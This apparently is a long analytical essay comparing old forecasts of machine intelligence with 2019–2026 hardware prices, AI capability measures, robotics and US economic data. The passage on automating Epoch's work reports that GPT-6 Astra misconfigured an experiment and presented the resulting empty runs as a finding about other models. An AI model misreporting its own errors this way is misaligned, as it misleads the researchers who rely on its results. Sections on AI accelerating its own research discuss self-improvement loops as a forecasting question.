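Later accounts disagree about the price in Kurzweil's forecast because his book gives more than one. The chapter on 2019 gives $4,000, in 1999 dollars, for a computer that does 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. The timeline at the back gives $1,000 for the same year, and the chapter on hardware gives $1,000 by around 2020, though its calculation starts from $2,000 worth of chips. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* used the $1,000 price but put the brain's speed at 20 billion calculations a second, a millionth of Kurzweil's figure.

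The $4,000 version is the easiest to meet, but $4,000 could not buy that much computing in 2019. At the RTX 3080's list price in 2020, it bought from a seventy-fifth of that amount with 32-bit numbers to a fifth with 4-bit numbers. The table shows the remaining gap at the RTX 5080's list price in January 2025, and when it would close if operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years from then.

| Precision | Remaining gap | Date it would close |
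|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 46-fold | 2038 |
| 16-bit | 12-fold | 2033 |
| 8-bit | 6-fold | 2031 |
| 4-bit | 3-fold | 2028 |

For the $1,000 version, the gaps are four times as large and the dates about five years later. Low precision is a fairer basis for judging Kurzweil's forecast than Moravec's, because Kurzweil was counting simple calculations for neural connections, and Bostrom had estimated that each of the brain's signals carries only about 5 bits. But each of Kurzweil's calculations needs a multiplication and an addition, which NVIDIA counts as two operations. Counting them that way doubles every gap and makes every date two and a half years later.

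The main error was in the doubling time. Kurzweil assumed that $2,000 bought 2 billion neural calculations a second in 1997 and that this would double 23 times by 2020. With 16-bit numbers, it doubled about 17 times, or once every 16 months instead of every 12, so the actual figure was about 60 times lower than he forecast. Past trend errors would justify a margin of about 12 years for a forecast of this kind, and the dates for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers still fall within it.

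His nearer-term forecasts were more accurate. He expected $1,000 to buy a trillion calculations a second in 2009, and graphics cards that cost less than $300 could do that in 2008. He expected supercomputers to reach 2 × 10^16 calculations a second around 2010, and China's Tianhe-2 passed that speed in 2013.

A company could afford the hardware without waiting for the price to fall to $4,000. Ten of NVIDIA's H100 chips could do about 2 × 10^16 8-bit operations a second, and Epoch AI puts their 2023 price at $30,000 each. The total of $300,000 was well below the $1 million that Grace thought a firm should be willing to pay for hardware that could replace a worker.

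### Memory fell further behind

Moravec also thought a humanlike machine would need 100 terabytes of memory, at about one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He expected memory to keep up with speed, because computers had always had about one megabyte for each million instructions per second. A computer with that ratio takes about a second to run through its whole memory.

Graphics cards do not follow Moravec's ratio. An RTX 5080 doing 32-bit arithmetic would need 56 terabytes of memory to match it, but has 16 gigabytes, about 3,500 times less. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper. In 2023, when it was unusually cheap at about $2 a gigabyte, Moravec's 100 terabytes cost $200,000, or roughly $107,000 in 1998 dollars, which was still about a hundred times too expensive. Kurzweil had expected a slightly larger amount to cost $1,000 that year, because he assumed that capacity per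 dollar would double every 18 months. After inflation, the actual doubling time from 1998 was about 2.4 years.

In 2023, five large hard disks with a total capacity of 100 terabytes cost about $1,500, which is within Moravec's budget, adjusted for inflation. But reading them from end to end takes about 22 hours, whereas his ratio calls for one second.

Moravec's memory requirement may be too high. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 0.7 terabytes at one byte each. That is less than a hundredth of his figure, but would still fill the memory of 42 RTX 5080s. For people who want to run such a model at home, memory is a bigger obstacle than speed.

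### More spending as well as lower prices

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in computing for AI. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a 16-fold increase after inflation. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period. Buyers therefore added about 40 times as much computing power in the last quarter of 2025 as in the first quarter of 2023. With constant spending, a 40-fold increase would have taken about nine years at the measured rate of improvement.

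Those chips both train models and run them. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. A doubling of operations per dollar every two years accounts for growth of about 1.4-fold a year, and larger budgets, longer training runs and lower precision account for the remaining factor of about three. Moravec had described the opposite for 1960 to 1990, when AI researchers spent less on each machine as prices fell and so gained almost no computing power.

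Buyers also paid very different prices for the same amount of computing. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought nearly six times as much performance as one spent on an H100, partly because Google designs its own chips and does not pay NVIDIA's profit margin. In early 2025, a dollar spent on the H20, which NVIDIA made for China to comply with US export rules, bought only a third as much as one spent on an H100.

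### Supply in 2026

Consumer graphics card prices rose sharply in 2026. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that they had risen 35 per cent in three months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, the cheapest air-cooled RTX 5090s cost at least three times their list price of $1,999. TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 6000 rumor points to a 2027 launch* reported that some sold for $9,000. In November, after AMD had raised its prices, Leong (2026) expected further increases of up to $500 on NVIDIA's cards in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*. These are prices for home users, and Epoch AI's figures for AI chips stop at the end of 2025, so neither shows whether large buyers faced similar increases.

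Home users were competing with data centres for memory chips from the same factories. In December 2025 Micron, one of the three big makers of memory chips, said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply more to data centres. Manufacturers can't quickly relieve such a shortage, because a new chip factory takes several years to build.

Our World in Data's price series leaves out the cost of electricity. Reaching Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 operations a second with 4-bit numbers takes 22 RTX 5080s. Together they use about 8,000 watts, 400 times as much as a brain. At 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, running them for a year costs about $10,500, nearly half their list price.

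Data centres also need money and permission to build. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, while it was spending heavily on data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data-centre project after residents objected to its demand for water and power.

Computing was still abundant by the standards of 1998. Two RTX 5080s could do more 64-bit arithmetic than the world's fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which cost tens of millions of dollars. Processor speed no longer limited most of what people had done with home computers in 1998, such as writing, keeping accounts and sending email. But the definition of computing abundance requires that computing no longer limit what people do with it, and in 2026 it limited how many AI models people could train and run.

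Useful machine intelligence may keep computing scarce for a time. Grace calculated that a $1,000 machine used for 40 hours a week over three years costs about 16 cents an hour. If it could do the work of a skilled person, it would earn several hundred times that, so firms would bid up the price of chips until factories met the demand. Moravec's price curve did not include this effect. Kurzweil expected people to spend more on computing as it improved, but he thought this would speed up progress. Higher spending may speed up progress over a decade by paying for research and new factories, but in 2026 buyers were mainly competing for a limited supply.

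## Machine intelligence and the economy up to 2026

By 2018, $1,000 bought a graphics card with the computing power Moravec thought a mind needed, if 16-bit arithmetic counts. Capable software took several years longer, and by late 2026 the effect on the economy was still hard to find in the statistics.

### What AI could do in 2020

The most capable language model of 2020 was GPT-3, which OpenAI described that May. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or imitate a style after seeing a few examples. When OpenAI asked people to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, they were right about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. But GPT-3 added four-digit numbers correctly only about a quarter of the time, and it often made up facts.

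AlphaFold 2, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape by experiment can take years. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. No biologist could have matched this by reasoning alone, but the system worked only on proteins.

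In 2020, no system combined the breadth of GPT-3 with the expert quality of AlphaFold 2, and no machine could write a substantial program or tidy an unfamiliar room. Vinge, Bostrom and the TechCast panel had allowed for machine intelligence by that year. It had not arrived, but none of them had ruled out a later date.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses those times to estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time. For GPT-3 that length was about 9 seconds. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The increase since GPT-3 is roughly 11,000-fold, or 13.4 doublings in six and a half years. That averages one doubling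 every 5.8 months, so the recent pace is faster than the average.

These task lengths are uncertain, and they are much shorter for reliable work, which matters because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate but only about one hour at 80 per cent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. The range is wide because METR had few tasks that long and often had to guess how long people would need for them.

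The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Other measures also show faster progress, at least in some fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability. On three of the measures, progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted the data about equally well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The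 same difficulty arose with Kurzweil's and von Foerster's curves.

The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, so companies can train a model by letting it try many times and rewarding the attempts that work. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### Famous problems and ordinary work

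By late 2026, AI had passed human level on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. It had proved the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems finding even a slightly better approximate answer is intractable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the latter proof in *The Mathocalypse* in October. In December the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

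Models did worse at the everyday work of a small research organisation. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would grade a colleague's. The best two models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. They tended to meet the easier ones, so this figure overstates how much of the job they did, and a manager would have sent every piece back.

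One of those models, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low for them to finish their answers. As a result, 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Nothing in the experiment exposed the mistake, whereas a mathematician's proof checker would have rejected an error of this kind at once.

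In November, Hong tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, but none of the six met the standard for employees. METR's staff found a similar weakness when they asked models to design new tests of AI, and they considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

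OpenAI also reports uneven results from using agents (models that carry out a series of steps unaided) in its own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours and failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs trained models.

By late 2026, AI had reached human level in parts of mathematics and programming, but fell short wherever the work required judging what matters. Forecasters in the 1990s had mostly expected machines to reach human level in all mental abilities at once. Moravec's comparison with animals implied that machines would master a lizard's skills long before a mathematician's, but the mathematical skills came first.

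### The Turing test

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, ran a Turing test close to the one Alan Turing proposed. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Nearly 300 people took part, some students and the rest paid online participants.

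| Program | Share of judges who chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to act as a particular kind of person | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without them | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without them | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without them | 21% |

GPT-4.5 scored above the 50 per cent expected of a perfect imitation, so judges found it more convincing than the real people, when it was told to play a young, introverted person who knows internet slang. Without those instructions, judges usually picked the real person as the human.

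Critics object that five minutes is short and that the judges had no special skill at spotting programs. Nearly a quarter of them chose ELIZA as the human, though it mostly turns the other person's words into questions. But judges who were guessing would have chosen ELIZA half the time, so the actual judges could tell a crude program from a person. A deeper objection is that the test rewards sounding human. GPT-4.5 passed this version of the test while still far from doing most people's jobs.

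In 2002 Kurzweil and Kapor each bet $10,000 on a harder test. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median ranking for humanness has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people. In two hours a judge can teach it a new game or return to something it mentioned an hour before. The bet was still open in late 2026. By then models could work coherently for much longer than two hours, so Kurzweil looks more likely to win, provided somebody trains a model to imitate human slowness and ignorance as well as human conversation.

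### Robots and driverless cars

Automation of physical work lagged behind. When Google DeepMind announced its model Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026, it reported that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. That is good for a proof of concept, but one failure in 25 would cause problems in routine production. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, in which the best general-purpose language model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling a simulated humanoid. Moravec did not expect human-like robots until 2050, but the lizard-level household robot he expected by 2010 had still not appeared.

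Waymo opened a taxi service with no safety drivers to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*. By Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure.

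Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, and all the driverless miles in Waymo's analysis came to less than a ten-thousandth of that. Even an invention that works can spread this slowly. Brooks's predictions about driverless cars held up as well as they did mainly because he expected a slow spread.

### The US economy in 2026

If AI had transformed the economy, output per hour of work should have risen unusually fast. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Some of the growth may well be due to AI, but nobody can observe what it would have been without AI.

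Total output grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the same quarter. *Axios* attributed the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI construction. Building a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not the centre is later put to good use, so this growth reflects companies' spending on AI and is little evidence of how they benefited from it. Imported chips add nothing to output at first, because statisticians subtract imports. The 4.3 per cent rate was also for one quarter in one country, while "The Long Boom" described decades of 6 per cent growth worldwide.

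The labour share is the part of national income that goes to employees as pay and benefits. According to the *International Business Times*, it was 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, which put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Most of the decline came before language models existed, with the share falling from roughly 58 per cent in 1970 to about 52 per cent in the mid-2010s. Economists blame foreign competition, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable companies, among other things. The share would also be expected to fall if machines were replacing workers, but AI could explain only part of the two or three points lost since the mid-2010s.

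The evidence on jobs is mixed. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found from payroll records that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. They controlled for shocks that affected whole firms, but overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic and higher interest rates, which hit some occupations harder than others, may also have contributed. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations across the whole workforce was changing only slightly faster than it had when earlier technologies such as the internet arrived. Neither study covers 2026. Nothing had happened on the scale of the RAND panel's 1964 forecast that office automation would displace a quarter of the workforce.

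More than a billion people were using AI by late 2026, so it had become part of daily life, but the economic figures do not show a transformation.

### Why the electric motor took forty years

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David tried to explain a similar puzzle, why computers had not raised productivity, by comparing them with electric motors. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took about two more decades to reach half, and the great rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

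The delay had to do with how factories were built. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion from the shaft to every machine. Owners built these factories with several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. When they first bought electric motors, many simply replaced the steam engine with one, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

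The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Managers could then arrange machines on one floor in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. But this required new buildings, as well as architects and managers who knew how to plan them, and few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still worked. The time between a working invention and its widespread, productive use is called the diffusion lag, and for the electric motor it was about forty years.

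By 2026, about four years had passed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In 1886, four years after Edison's first power stations opened, an economist looking for electricity's effect in the productivity figures would have found nothing. The ordinary economic figures for 2026 are therefore weak evidence about AI's eventual effect, but much stronger evidence against forecasts that society would change at almost the same time as the machines.

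### The case that AI will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied this history to AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between the invention of new methods, the development of products, and adoption. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only invention, while adoption depends on how fast people, firms and laws can change.

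"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a program meant to warn American hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the developer's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. Developers can find such problems only by trying a product in the real world, carefully and on a small scale at first, as they have with driverless cars.

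Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that counting users exaggerates how far AI has spread. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it little. Workers used it for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If it makes people 25 per cent more productive in those hours, output per hour rises by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent. If use had tripled from 3.5 per cent of working hours by 2026, the gain would be about 2.6 per cent. Spread over four years, that is 0.65 per cent a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity.

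Part of their argument has aged badly, because software does not need a new building and AI has reached users far faster than motors or personal computers did. But their main distinction, between having access to AI and reorganising work around it, fits the evidence of 2026 well. In a survey that September by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, 637 American and British scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. Yet 41 per cent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. AI had made it easier to come up with ideas, and testing them in the laboratory had become the bottleneck.

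### Whether AI can shorten the lag

The strongest reason to doubt the comparison between AI and the electric motor is that AI might be able to redesign the workplace around itself, which a motor could not do. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, and explain itself to the staff. It may also improve itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems find improvements that lead to better AI systems, which find more improvements. Many copies could work on this in parallel, day and night. If the result were an AI that could take over a job much as a new employee does, firms would have little need to reorganise first.

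The best evidence for the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on a combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but only 1.4 times as fast when METR included other developers' models. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other developers' models. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

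METR also ran an experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This was a pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, so the gain on vaguer research is probably smaller.

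OpenAI has made larger claims. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that its human researchers work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also warned that overall progress would probably not increase as fast as such measures, since research has many other bottlenecks.

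Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is much less useful in practice than test scores suggest. An extrapolation from test scores implied that in September 2026 AI could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. Naam calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate and 177 times Google's. The equivalent for real research work was therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The comparison may understate AI's ability, because some of the tasks that staff gave it may have been impossible for anyone. But even if Naam's ratios were ten times too high, AI would reliably complete tasks of only about two hours.

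A shortage of computing power may also slow the loop, since both researchers and AI agents need chips to run experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest version of this objection, in which extra labour hardly helps. He still finds it plausible that the shortage will slow progress later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He points out that METR saw no bottleneck ahead, and that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away. But Anthropic had also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and METR (2026) says that in September it thought it unlikely that Anthropic's newest model could fully automate AI research.

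All of this concerns the speed of invention. Suppose a use of AI needs two years of further research and then eight years for firms and regulators to adapt. Doubling the speed of research cuts the total from ten years to nine. If AI also halves the time needed to adapt, the total falls to five. The dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore mostly about the time needed to adapt, which the studies at Anthropic and OpenAI barely address. Chan and colleagues take the loop seriously but doubt that institutions would speed up along with it, and they warn that workers could lose their jobs faster than they can retrain.

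There are a few signs that organisations can adapt quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, from their tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. But Epoch AI is about the easiest case one could find, because it is small, knows AI well, and needed no new building or regulator's permission. Adapting is harder for hospitals, courts and car makers, and the evidence on them up to 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

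### The forecasts at both dates

The table uses each forecaster's own date and counts lateness to the end of 2026 where the event had still not happened.

| Forecast | Forecast date | Arrived by 2020? | Arrived by late 2026? | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do any work a person can (Simon) | 1985 | No | No | At least 41 years |
| Machine scores above 150 on IQ tests (RAND panel) | 1990 | No | Probably | More than 30 years |
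| World economy grows 6 per cent a year ("The Long Boom") | 2005 | No | No | At least 21 years |
| Household robot with a lizard-like mind (Moravec) | 2010 | No | No | At least 16 years |
| $4,000 computer matches the brain's raw power (Kurzweil) | 2019 | No | No | At least 7 years |
| People have relationships with automated personalities (Kurzweil) | 2019 | Rarely | Yes | Up to 7 years |
| Brain-equivalent computer for about $1,000 (Moravec) | 2020s | With 16-bit numbers | With 32-bit numbers too, at list price | On time |
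| AI replaces routine knowledge work (TechCast) | 2019–2031 | No | In part | Not yet late |
| Superhuman intelligence (Vinge) | 2005–2030 | No | Only in some fields | Not yet late |
| Human-level machine intelligence (Kurzweil) | 2029 | No | Only in some fields | Not yet due |
| Profound transformation of human life (Kurzweil) | 2040s | No | No | Not yet due |
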